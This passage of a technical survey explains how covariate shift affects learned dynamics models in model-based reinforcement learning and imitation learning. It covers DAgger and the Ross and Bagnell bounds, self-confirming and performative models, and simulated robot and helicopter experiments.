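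If a repair takes four steps at the full cost of 1 each, then $u = 4$, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ the extra cost is at most 4, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. On a cliff edge, where no repair is possible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$.

DAgger guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the single policy that best fits the pooled data of all $N$ rounds.

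### No-regret learning

It is not obvious that a good fit to pooled data should lead to good behaviour, since each refit changes the policy and so the states it visits. The missing step comes from online learning, the theory of learners that must commit to a prediction rule before they see the data that will test it. If $m_i$ is the rule that the learner commits to in round $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on that round's data, its average regret is

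$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(m_i)\;-\;\min_m\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(m).$$

The first term is the average loss of the rules the learner used, and the second is the average loss of the best single rule in hindsight. A learning algorithm is no-regret if the difference goes to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, even when the data change unfavourably from round to round.

In DAgger, the data for round $i$ come from running that round's policy, so $\ell_i(m_i)$ measures the policy's error in the states it reaches itself, before any refit. Testing on fixed recordings cannot measure this. Suppose one policy fits the pooled data with an error of 0.02, and the average regret has fallen to 0.01. Then the policies' average error in their own states was 0.03, and at least one policy had an error of 0.03 or less.

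Refitting to all past data is an online learning method known as follow-the-leader. It is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, as in regularised linear regression. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so for the usual black-box model no-regret is an assumption. Engineers can at least check it by recording each model's error on the next batch before refitting, then comparing the average of these errors with the final model's error on the pooled data.

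### The bound for a single batch

In their paper on system identification, Ross and Bagnell extended this analysis from policies to dynamics models, and began with a method that fits the model only once. Engineers sample states and actions from an exploration distribution $\nu$, record the next states, fit a model and plan with it. The result is a policy $\hat\pi$, which can be compared with any other policy $\pi'$. Let $J$ be the expected total cost with a discount factor $\gamma$ on each later step, and let $\hat J$ be the same quantity computed in the model. Then

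$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')=\big[J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big].$$

The middle bracket is the planner's shortfall, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$, which is at most zero if the planner finds the best policy in the model. The outer brackets are the model's errors in estimating the cost of each policy. Each is at most $K/2$ times the average model error over the states and actions that the policy visits, where $K=\gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $C$ is the range of the cost per step. Model error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state.

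However, the engineers fit the model to samples from $\nu$, so a good fit limits only $\epsilon_\nu$, the average error under $\nu$. How much larger the error can be under a policy depends on its coverage ratio,

$$c(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},$$

where $D_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions under $\pi$. The average error under $\pi$ is then at most $c(\pi)\,\epsilon_\nu$. Substituting this into the outer brackets gives the batch bound:

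$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,K\,\epsilon_\nu .$$

There are problems in which the two sides are equal, so no better bound of this form is possible.

The ratio $c(\pi')$ is unavoidable, because no method can be expected to match a policy that operates where there is little data. The ratio $c(\hat\pi)$ is the weakness of the batch method. Engineers do not know it until the planner has finished, and model exploitation tends to make it large. The best way to limit it for every policy the planner might return is often to sample all states and actions equally, but the ratio then grows with the number of states and actions. Equal sampling also usually requires putting the system into any chosen state. A simulator may allow this, but engineers cannot put a real driver into a chosen state of hurry and inattention. If they can only run the system forward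 from its normal starting points, the new policy may be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data.

More data do not solve this problem. The error $\epsilon_\nu$ has two parts. One comes from having too few samples and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ samples. The other remains because even the best model in the class is imperfect. Earlier guarantees, including that of Abbeel and Ng, assumed that the second part was zero. An agnostic analysis drops this assumption, so the coverage ratios multiply an error that more data cannot eliminate.

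### The bound for repeated fitting

The iterative method of Ross and Bagnell starts from any initial model and the best policy under it. In each round, engineers collect half of the new transitions by sampling from $\nu$ and half by running the current policy. They then refit the model on all the data collected so far and plan again. To match the discounted cost, they stop each run of the policy with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and keep only the last transition. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each transition kept this way takes 100 steps on average, which would be a lot of interaction if each run involved a person.

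In any one round, let $e_\pi$ be the model's average error where the current policy goes, and $e_\nu$ its average error under the exploration distribution. The decomposition used for the batch bound also applies here, but $e_\pi$ needs no coverage ratio because the round's data include the current policy's own states and actions. The model's errors can therefore make the policy worse than $\pi'$ by at most

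$$\frac K2\big(e_\pi+c(\pi')\,e_\nu\big)\;\le\;c(\pi')\,K\,\frac{e_\pi+e_\nu}{2}.$$

The inequality holds because a coverage ratio is never below 1. The fraction on the right is the model's average error on the round's data, half of which come from each source. Averaging over the rounds gives

$$J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+c(\pi')\,K\,\epsilon_{\text{pool}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a policy picked at random from the sequence, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is now the planner's average shortfall, and $\epsilon_{\text{pool}}$ is the average error of each round's model on the data of that round. A no-regret algorithm brings $\epsilon_{\text{pool}}$ down to a level set by how well the best model in the class fits the pooled data. The best policy in the sequence does at least as well as $\bar\pi$. The last policy often does too, but the theory guarantees this only if the states and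 actions that successive policies visit settle down.

For example, suppose close merges make up 0.1% of the recorded data, and the learned policy spends half its time in them. If the learned policy's merges have the same mix of states and actions as the recorded ones, its coverage ratio is $0.5/0.001 = 500$. If the comparison policy's ratio is 2, the batch bound multiplies the model error by $(500+2)/2 = 251$, and the iterative bound multiplies it by 2.

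These factors exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because the two bounds measure model error on different data. Suppose the model is perfect everywhere except in close merges, where its error is 1. Its average error on the recordings is 0.001, and the batch bound on the extra cost is $0.251K$. In a round of the iterative method, close merges make up about a quarter of the data. If refitting does not improve the model there and the policy keeps merging closely, the average error is about 0.25 and the iterative bound is about $0.5K$, which is worse than the batch bound. If refitting cuts the error in close merges to 0.01, the iterative bound falls to about $0.005K$. Repeated fitting therefore helps only if the model class can learn the dynamics in the region that the policy visits.

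The factor $K$ is the same in both bounds and grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ is $9{,}900\,C$, while the total cost can vary by only $100\,C$, so even the allowance of $0.005K$ is about half of that range. DAgger for imitation avoids the square when an expert can recover from mistakes with little added cost, but the bound for dynamics models has no term like $u$. Refitting removes the penalty for covariate shift from this bound, but not the quadratic dependence on the horizon.

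### Why half the data are exploration

A planner can choose a good policy only if the model predicts that policy's results well, even while the system is following a different one. The exploration half of the data serves this purpose. In Abbeel and Ng's loop, the teacher's data enter only at the start, so after 49 more rounds of equal size they make up 2% of the pool. If the model class cannot fit all the data at once, refitting makes the model less accurate on the teacher's path in order to fit the rest better. The model may then predict worse results for the teacher's way of doing the task than it would really give, and the planner will not return to it. Ross and Bagnell found that this loop reached a plateau in their helicopter simulations, which they attribute to the lack of continuing exploration.

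The derivation above also gives the price of neglecting exploration. If exploration data make up a share $\alpha$ of every round, the multiplier on the model error becomes

$$\frac12\max\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha},\ \frac{c(\pi')}{\alpha}\right).$$

For a coverage ratio of 2, the multiplier is 2 when the share is one half and 50 when it is 2%. The best share would be two thirds, which lowers the multiplier only to 1.5, so an even split is a reasonable choice when nobody knows the ratio.

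The ideal exploration distribution $\nu$ is the distribution of states and actions under a near-optimal policy, so exploration doesn't have to involve unusual actions. Ross and Bagnell suggest approximating $\nu$ with expert demonstrations, knowledge of the task or a desired path. For the merging car, recordings of skilled drivers merging could supply the exploration half of the data without new experiments on the road. This would considerably reduce the live data needed, provided that other drivers react to the robot car as they do to cars driven by people.

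### What the guarantee leaves open

The loop may fail to produce a good policy if no model in the class fits the pooled data. According to Ross and Bagnell, this is the only way it can fail given a good planner and good exploration data, and they recommend using a better model class when it happens. A batch method, in contrast, can produce a bad policy even when its training error is low.

A poor fit is harder to recognise when the model predicts people. Engineers cannot observe the true probabilities of a driver's next action, so they usually score a model by the probability it gave to the action the driver took. A low score can mean that the model is poor or that drivers are unpredictable, and only the first counts as model error in the bounds.

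The guarantee also does not rule out collisions in the early rounds, because it concerns only the average over many rounds and the best policy among them. Abbeel and Ng argue that policies meant to perform well tend to be more benign than policies meant to explore. None of the dozens they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had. That experience is useful, but their theorem does not guarantee that such policies are benign, and a planner with a poor model of a driver may try a dangerous merge because it looks efficient.

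Finally, the guarantee applies only to comparison policies that the exploration distribution $\nu$ covers. If $\nu$ never includes some action that a better policy relies on, that policy's coverage ratio is infinite, and so is the bound. The system may then never find the better policy, even if its model fits all its data perfectly.

### Self-confirming models

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the same situation in game theory. It defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best response to their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody played differently, but since nobody does, no player observes anything that contradicts them. In a system with a self-confirming model, the dynamics model takes the place of a player's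 beliefs.

For example, a delivery robot often meets people in a narrow hospital corridor. If it waits for the person to pass, it loses 10 seconds. If it drives on, it loses 4 seconds when the person steps aside and 20 when both have to stop. People would step aside 90% of the time, so driving on would lose 5.6 seconds on average. But the robot's model estimates this chance at 10%, which gives an expected loss of 18.4 seconds. The robot therefore always waits, and never observes how people respond when it drives on. Its model correctly predicts what people do when it waits, and the 10% estimate stays the same even after thousands more encounters.

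A little exploration is enough to end this. Suppose the robot drives on in one encounter out of twenty, whatever its model predicts. The policy of always driving on then has a coverage ratio of about 20, so its bound is weak but finite. Driving on becomes the better choice once the model's estimate exceeds 62.5%. If the original estimate counts as much as ten earlier encounters, about 20 attempts will raise it that far, which takes about 400 encounters at this rate. The model predicts that each early attempt will waste more than eight seconds, although the attempts actually save time on average.

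This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's claim that a teacher's demonstration makes exploration unnecessary, because they promise only a policy about as good as the teacher's. If the teacher always waited in the corridor, a robot that always waits meets that standard and the loop stops.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) connects such false beliefs to a warning by the economist Robert Lucas that relations estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Fudenberg and Levine find that a false belief about what has not been tried underlies both cases, though its effects differ.

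### When people respond to the policy itself

The bounds so far assume that the dynamics stay fixed, but Lucas's warning is about people whose dynamics change. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose use changes the data they are later trained on. For instance, if a bank charges a customer more interest because it predicts that they may default, the higher rate makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that refitting returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own use produces.

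Their example of a biased coin shows that the two can differ, and it translates easily into traffic. Let $X$ be $+1$ if the gap in front of a driver is long and $-1$ if it is short. The model predicts that she lets the car in with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is

$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\lambda\theta X .$$

Here $\mu$ describes her habits, and $\lambda$ describes how strongly the prediction affects her behavior by changing how the car drives. If the model predicts that she will yield, the car commits early and she yields more often. If $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.2 and $\theta$ starts at 0, successive refits give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value $\mu/(1-\lambda) = 0.25$. At that value, the model correctly predicts that she yields 75% of the time when the gap is long.

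The performatively optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\lambda)$, or one third. This model predicts that the driver yields 83% of the time at a long gap, while the true figure is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its stronger predictions make the driver more predictable. Refitting on the data this model produces would give a smaller $\theta$. The optimal model may not be desirable, since a driver may gain nothing from becoming easier to predict.

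Refitting may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In one of their counterexamples, the data respond abruptly. A traffic version would be that drivers never yield to a car whose model predicts at least a 50% chance of yielding, but always yield if it predicts less. Repeated refitting then makes the model alternate between predicting that all drivers yield and that none do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives no guarantee that repeated refitting converges when any of the three conditions fails. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead.

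Even when refitting converges, the stable model can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a small example. Suppose that using a model with parameter $\theta$ produces the single data point $z = 0.7\,\theta$, and that the loss is $-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2$. Each refit multiplies $\theta$ by 0.7, so the parameter converges to zero. But a model's loss on its own data is $-0.2\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. If $\theta$ can range from $-10$ to $10$, refitting converges to a loss of 0, while $\theta = \pm 10$ would give a loss of $-20$. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models are close together when the data depend only weakly on the model. In this example the dependence is weak enough for refitting to converge but too strong for that result to be informative.

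A dynamics model avoids part of this problem because it already includes people's reactions to the robot's current action, though not their reactions to what they have come to expect of it. Exploring single actions is not enough to learn the effect of these expectations. A corridor robot that drives on once in twenty encounters learns how people react when a robot that normally waits surprises them. If it always drove on, they might step aside earlier or start to avoid the corridor.

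Miller and colleagues propose first learning how the data depend on the model in use, then choosing the model with the best predicted result. With people who adapt slowly, this would mean running several policies, each long enough for them to adapt to it.

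## Simulation experiments without people

The bounds limit how large prediction errors can get, but only experiments can show how large they are in ordinary systems. Researchers often run these experiments with a simulator in place of the real world. The learner sees only the simulator's data, while the researchers know the true dynamics and can repeat any trial. This section covers simulated physical systems, such as walking robots, robot arms and a helicopter, so the dynamics stay fixed and no one is at risk.

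### How fast errors grow

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction error depends on the horizon. They trained a one-step model on 100 trajectories and rolled it out along 100 others, feeding in the recorded actions. This is early work with small neural networks, and later designs are more stable over long horizons.

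Their main test system has a state of three numbers. Each step multiplies the state by a matrix, then adds a random action and a little noise. The researchers set all the eigenvalues of the matrix, which engineers call poles, to a single value $\rho$. This value plays roughly the same role as the Lipschitz constant $L$ in the earlier bound. A disturbance eventually dies out if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1.

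With poles well below 1, the error fell over the first few steps and then stayed level rather than compounding. It was about the same for every pole below 0.25. As the pole approached 1, the predictions quickly became worse. Above 1, they diverged so fast that the researchers could not sensibly compute or plot the error.

A level error curve is limited evidence of a good model, because in a stable system the influence of the starting state fades and the state then stays near zero. This takes about 22 steps for a pole of 0.5 and about 168 for a pole of 0.9. Lambert and colleagues also tested a "model" that predicts zero at every step, and on this system it did about as well as the neural network. Such a model is useless for control because it predicts the same result for every action. Similarly, a driver model that always predicts constant speed could score well on recordings of a quiet motorway.

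Errors can also level off because the true state can only move so far. The researchers trained a model on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic but stay within a limited region, circling one of two points and switching between them. The prediction error did not grow beyond a size set by the distance between the two points. If a model cannot predict whether a driver will yield, its error is similarly limited by the distance between where she ends up if she yields and where she ends up if she doesn't.

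After instability, the largest source of error was information the network lacked. Each trajectory had its own randomly drawn matrices, so the same action had different effects in different trajectories, and the network's input did not show which matrices applied. When the researchers removed the effect of the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold. Recordings of many drivers have the same problem if each driver reacts differently to the same merge, and a larger network would not help.

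Other properties of the system affected the size of the error more than its growth. Extra noise made predictions less accurate at every step but did not make the errors grow faster. When the researchers enlarged the state from 3 numbers to as many as 81, errors compounded much faster, because the larger matrices also amplified differences more. Once they limited that amplification, errors started higher in the larger systems but grew no faster.

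For this simple system, neither the width of the network's layers nor training on more than about ten trajectories had much effect on the error. In three simulated robot tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, stabilising a small quadrotor and reaching with an arm), the type of model mattered more, but no type was the most accurate in all three.

In the robot tasks, the one-step error was lowest where the training data were densest. In the balancing tasks, controllers bring the robot close to its target and keep it there, so most of the data come from that region. A model trained on these data predicts well when the robot is steady but badly when it is falling, which is when a planner most needs good predictions.

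Second, errors rose about tenfold when the researchers let the policy react to the predicted states instead of feeding in recorded actions. A planner that tests a policy in a model has to work this way, so engineers who test a model only by replaying recorded actions will underestimate its errors in planning.

### Long rollouts from fixed data

A policy trained in a model learned from a fixed dataset can exploit the model's errors. Most methods guard against this by subtracting reward for actions unlike those in the data and keeping rollouts to a few steps. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) dropped both precautions and let rollouts run for hundreds of steps.

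Longer rollouts might seem certain to make matters worse, but short ones depend heavily on another estimate that can be wrong. A rollout of $H$ steps gives predicted rewards for those steps only, so a learned value function $\hat Q$ has to estimate everything that follows:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{j+1}\;+\;\gamma^{H}\hat Q(\hat s_H,\hat a_H).$$

Ni and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the value function's estimate a weight of 0.90 after a 10-step rollout and 0.08 after 256 steps. Value functions trained on fixed data tend to overrate actions missing from the data, because those actions are never tried and the estimates are never corrected. Longer rollouts shift weight from the value function to the rewards that the model predicts, which helps only if the model remains usable for that long.

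To find out where the model is usable, the researchers trained 128 networks on the same recordings from different random starting weights and kept the 100 that best predicted held-out data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. Each rollout uses one network throughout, as if it were the true dynamics, and the policy has to do well on average over all 100.

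A rollout stops when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, so its length depends on which states the policy reaches. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The researchers also tried a stricter limit, stopping a rollout when the difference exceeded its 90th percentile in the recorded data. This cut rollouts to roughly one to ten steps, and on 16 of 28 data sets the resulting policies failed almost completely. The value function had overestimated their rewards.

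The networks also include layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden features at every step so that they always have the same overall length. If there are $k$ features and a weight matrix $W$ turns them into a predicted change of state, that change can be no larger than $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$. After $H$ steps the predicted state is then at most

$$H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$$

from where it started. The distance can grow only linearly, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows exponential growth for $L$ above 1. However, the limit applies to how far a prediction can travel and does not make the prediction accurate. A model that predicts the wrong direction at every step satisfies it too.

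Ni and colleagues tested the effect of layer normalisation by training models with and without it on six data sets from simulated legged robots. They rolled each model out along recordings from three sources: random actions, the mixed experience of a policy in training, and a blend of a middling and an expert policy. This gave 18 set-ups with 200 rollouts each. Without normalisation, the median error exploded in 12 of the 18 set-ups and the 95th percentile exploded in 16. With normalisation, neither exploded in any set-up.

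The failures without normalisation clearly demonstrate covariate shift. Models trained on random actions kept a stable median error when the test actions were also random, but the error exploded under the actions of more skilled policies. A robot that moves at random mostly stumbles and twitches, so its data contain little about fast, regular running. Any policy that improves during training moves from stumbling towards running. Even the 95th percentile of the error stayed stable in only two set-ups. In both, the models had learned from the mixed experience of a policy in training, and the test actions were random. That experience covers the widest range of behaviour and includes random actions from the start of training.

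### What the recordings must cover

Among experiments with fixed data, these results make the strongest case that better methods can take the place of new data. The researchers tested the full method on 33 data sets from simulated locomotion, hand manipulation and maze navigation. It achieved the highest average score yet reported on seven of them, although the lead was statistically significant on only three. How well it did depended on what the recordings covered:

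| Recordings | Data sets | Data sets where the method was among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random actions | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Narrow recordings contain little besides a competent way of acting. In the maze data, for instance, a planning program had steered the robot along a few corridors between goals. On these data sets the method averaged 29 points, against 65 for the best pessimistic method that uses a model. In the large mazes it almost never reached the goal. The researchers also attribute the poor results to the contact between the robot's legs and the ground, which is hard to model, and to rewards that come only at the goal.

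Pessimism still helps with some narrow data sets. On recordings of a middling policy for a one-legged hopping robot, the method scored 54 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. A well-chosen penalty for uncertain predictions raised the score to 106. But the best penalty size differed between tasks, and in the mazes every penalty made the results worse.

Recordings of ordinary traffic probably resemble the narrow data sets, because they have regular gaps and few deviations. More hours of the same traffic would make the networks' predictions agree more closely for normal driving but would add little information about close merges.

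Even this method needs some new data. The researchers had to set two parameters for each data set, trying up to 15 combinations on the locomotion tasks, and they chose the best by running the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and the rival methods were tuned the same way. But these test runs produce on-policy data, which is used to select a policy rather than to fit a model. If the environment contained people, each combination would need its own trial with them. Ni and colleagues list selection without such trials as future work.

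The policy can also gather information while it is in use, because it has a memory of the current episode. The researchers illustrate this with a two-lever machine. The recordings cover only the first lever, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always pulls the first lever. A policy trained on many possible versions of the second lever tries that lever briefly and then stays with whichever pays better. This policy loses a little when the second lever is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

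This is a way to escape a self-confirming model. A delivery robot trained like this might drive on a few times in the hospital corridor, find that people step aside, and stop waiting. But the robot learns this from people in the corridor, so the method moves some of the exploration from training to use. In the locomotion tasks, memory made less difference than the lever example might suggest. Without memory, the average score was 4 points lower on one group of data sets (76 instead of 80) and 2 points higher on another (67 instead of 65).

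### The simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell's 2012 experiment is still the most carefully controlled comparison here for data that a system gathers on its own policy. They used Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. They fitted linear models to the nonlinear simulated helicopter, so the experiment tests the agnostic case that their theory addresses.

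They compared the batch method, Abbeel and Ng's loop, and their own iterative method (also called DAgger), which splits its data evenly between exploration and on-policy data. Each method received the same number of transitions in each round. They repeated every experiment 20 times, using the same 20 random seeds for each method.

The researchers also tested three exploration distributions. The first sampled states and actions along the desired flight path with a little random noise. The second ran an expert controller, and the third ran the same controller with noise added to its controls. The expert was a program derived from the true dynamics near the desired path, which are available only in a simulator.

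The first task was to hover while random forces and torques pushed the helicopter about. The starting model assumed that the state stays the same apart from the control changes, and each method learned corrections to it from 100 new transitions per round. Training lasted 50 rounds in the variant where the controls acted at once and 100 rounds in the variant where they acted one step late. The delay makes the next state harder to predict because the current state does not include a command that has not yet taken effect.

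The iterative method clearly beat the batch method with every exploration distribution, and it reached a good policy sooner. Its policies eventually flew well with all three distributions, while in each variant the batch method's policies flew well with only one. An engineer with a real helicopter would have had to fly the policies to find out which one.

The iterative method also ended up flying better than the expert. The expert used a linear approximation that is accurate near hover, but the noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from hover. The learned model was also linear, but it did better because it fitted the states the helicopter actually reached, even though this made it less accurate near hover.

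The second task was to fly four circles of a nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis at a fixed speed and distance with its nose pointing at the axis. The dynamics differ along the path, so each method learned a separate linear correction for every time step, from 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. The helicopter could not perform the manoeuvre with the starting model. With every exploration distribution, the iterative method learned to fly it well and again outperformed the batch method.

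Abbeel and Ng's loop improved on the first hovering policy, then levelled off because it lacked new expert data. In the funnel, it improved only slightly.

Ross and Bagnell also tried a method that adjusts the policy directly without learning a model. With 100 transitions per round, the policy barely improved because that was too little data to tell which adjustments helped. A model learned from the same transitions can be used to evaluate policies that haven't been flown.

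It is uncertain how far these results carry over to neural networks. A linear model has to give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another, so it matters a lot which region the data come from. A large network can fit both regions if it has data from both, so it has less need for an even balance between the two sources. It still needs data from the region that the new policy visits, as the failures of the networks trained on random actions show.

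### Looking for exploitable errors

Running the policy that looks best in the current model exposes the model's optimistic errors but can miss its pessimistic ones. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to search for both. Let $V_\pi(M)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the true environment and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ the total that the model predicts. They choose the model by solving

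$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big| .$$

The formula describes a game in which one player looks for the policy whose reward the model predicts least accurately, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that error.

The absolute value matters for self-confirming models. In the corridor example, the predicted and true losses differ by 12.8 seconds for always driving on and by zero for always waiting. The first player would therefore choose to drive on, and the resulting data would correct the model.

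Checking every policy is impossible, but the gap can be broken down into steps. At each step of a run, the model's prediction differs a little from what happens, which changes the predicted reward from then on. The gap for the whole run is the discounted sum of these changes. Engineers can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, with the one-step error as the reward, to find the policy with the largest gap. Dann and colleagues prove an equivalence of this kind, in which a second function, the critic, is trained to measure the one-step error. They also prove convergence for a procedure that alternates between collecting data in this way and refitting the model.

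In experiments on continuous control tasks, the approach reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained entirely in the learned simulator performed close to the best possible in the true environment. If prediction error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, this reduction is equivalent to collecting 2.3 to 4.8 times as much data from those regions. However, the method targets these regions, so the error reduction does not measure how accurate the model is elsewhere.

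A model's inaccuracy may not matter if it doesn't affect the predicted reward. Dann and colleagues describe an environment where a television shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static reproduces the scene poorly but predicts the reward of every policy perfectly, while a model trained for general accuracy would use much of its capacity on the static. However, this standard ignores anything the reward leaves out. If a delivery robot's reward counts only its travel time, a model that ignores whether people feel startled can also be perfect by this standard.

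The search for model errors is more intrusive than the exploration in the helicopter experiments, where Ross and Bagnell could take their exploration data from an expert who was flying well. A policy that maximises the model's error seeks out situations where the model is most wrong in ways that affect reward, which for a driving model could mean repeated close merges. This is an efficient way to choose data in a simulator, but on the road it would come close to what Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid when they replaced the pilot's extreme stick movements with ordinary attempts at the task.

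### Refreshing a robot's world model

Recent robot systems use much larger models but have the same problem when a policy changes. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Its dynamics model, known in this area as a world model, generates video of what the camera would see after each movement. A separate network judges from the video whether the task has succeeded. The policy can then practise in generated video instead of on a robot.

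The generated video can look convincing but be wrong. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the video shows a successful grasp, but the real robot misses the object when it carries out the same plan. If training rewards the success in the video, the policy learns to produce more such misses. Jiang and colleagues call this hallucination, and it is a form of model exploitation.

They reduce compounding error in three ways. The model always receives the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. During training, they add mild noise to the recent frames so the model learns to continue from imperfect frames like those it generates. They also start some imagined rollouts in the middle of a task, close to states where the current policy tends to fail. The model then predicts only the few decisive moments, without first generating a long approach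 in which errors could build up.

These measures cannot prevent covariate shift, since the policy keeps changing as it practises. The researchers first trained the model on 1,500 trajectories of the original policy and improved the policy inside it. To address the shift, they then ran the improved policy in the true environment for 1,000 trajectories and used these to refine the model. This schedule returns to the environment only once, whereas the helicopter loop has 50 or 100 rounds, so nobody has to supervise the robot or reset objects while the policy is practising.

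They tested the system on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, so the "true environment" here is a simulator. Every method that continued training beyond imitation received 2,500 trajectories for each group of ten tasks. One competing method used them to improve the policy directly, without a model. Another, WMPO, used them to train a video model, then trained the policy inside that model. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four groups of tasks. "Weak start" means the initial policy had learned from a single demonstration trajectory, and "strong start" means it had learned from the full set.

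| Method | Weak start | Weak start, long tasks only | Strong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 | 88.1 |
| Direct improvement | 44.6 | 14.6 | 89.7 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 92.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 69.5 | 35.8 | 96.0 |

From the weak start, the new system gained 29 percentage points over imitation. Its lead over WMPO was 18.6 points, but not all of this comes from the refresh, because the two systems also use different video models and only the new one starts rollouts in the middle of a task. These success rates do not include a comparison with the same system trained on 2,500 trajectories of the original policy, which would isolate what the new data contributed.

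Direct improvement gained only about four points even though it gathered all of its trajectories with its own changing policy, so on-policy data are not enough by themselves. The helicopter experiments gave a similar result for learning without a model. With a small budget, the source of the data matters, and so does the number of other plans the data help to evaluate.

### How much new data is enough

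The new trajectories made up 40% of the data in this system, and the current policy supplied half of the data in the helicopter experiments. Both figures are design choices rather than measured minimums. A much smaller share could sometimes be enough, because on-policy data come from regions where the old data are sparse.

In the earlier example, close merges make up 0.1% of the recorded transitions and half of the new policy's transitions. Among 10,000 recorded transitions, 10 are from close merges. Running the new policy for 100 transitions adds about 50 more, which makes the data set only 1% larger but gives it six times as many examples of close merges. If the model's error on close merges shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, it falls by a factor of about 2.4. Engineers would need 50,000 more transitions from ordinary recordings to get the same 50 examples.

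But the 60 examples are only 0.6% of the pooled data. A model that cannot fit everything will still fit ordinary traffic at the expense of the new examples. The linear helicopter models would have had the same problem without a fixed balance of sources. Engineers can give the new examples more weight when they refit the model, which requires no more live data. Whether 100 transitions are enough then depends on how varied the merges are. If they all involve the same cautious driver, the model will learn little about other drivers.

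One refresh may not be enough, because the next policy may visit states that the 100 transitions did not include. In the helicopter experiments, the researchers could simply continue for 100 rounds.

### Failures that cost nothing

The helicopter comparison supports a causal conclusion because both methods used the same budget, models and random seeds, and only the source of the data differed. Such a comparison would be hard to run with people because engineers would have to test both a poor policy and a good one on the same drivers many times, and the drivers would remember the earlier rounds.

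However, the same number of transitions can cost different amounts to collect. The first hovering experiment used 5,000 transitions of a twentieth of a second each, or just over four minutes of recorded flight. With a real helicopter, a single crash would cost far more than four minutes of flying, but in the simulator every transition counts the same, whether the aircraft is steady or about to hit the ground. Ross and Bagnell ended a training run when the helicopter had strayed too far from hovering, because someone would have had to recover a real one at that point. In the simulator, they could simply start the next run.

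Much of the value of new data also comes from failures. Jiang and colleagues deliberately start imagined rollouts near states where the policy has failed. Even at the final success rate of 69.5%, the policy that collected their 1,000 new trajectories would have failed in about 300 of them. On a simulated table, these failures are dropped or misplaced objects. If each trajectory were an attempt to merge in front of a driver, the same data set would contain about 300 failed merges, and a comparison at equal data budgets would count each one the same as a successful merge.

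## A driving experiment with simulated people

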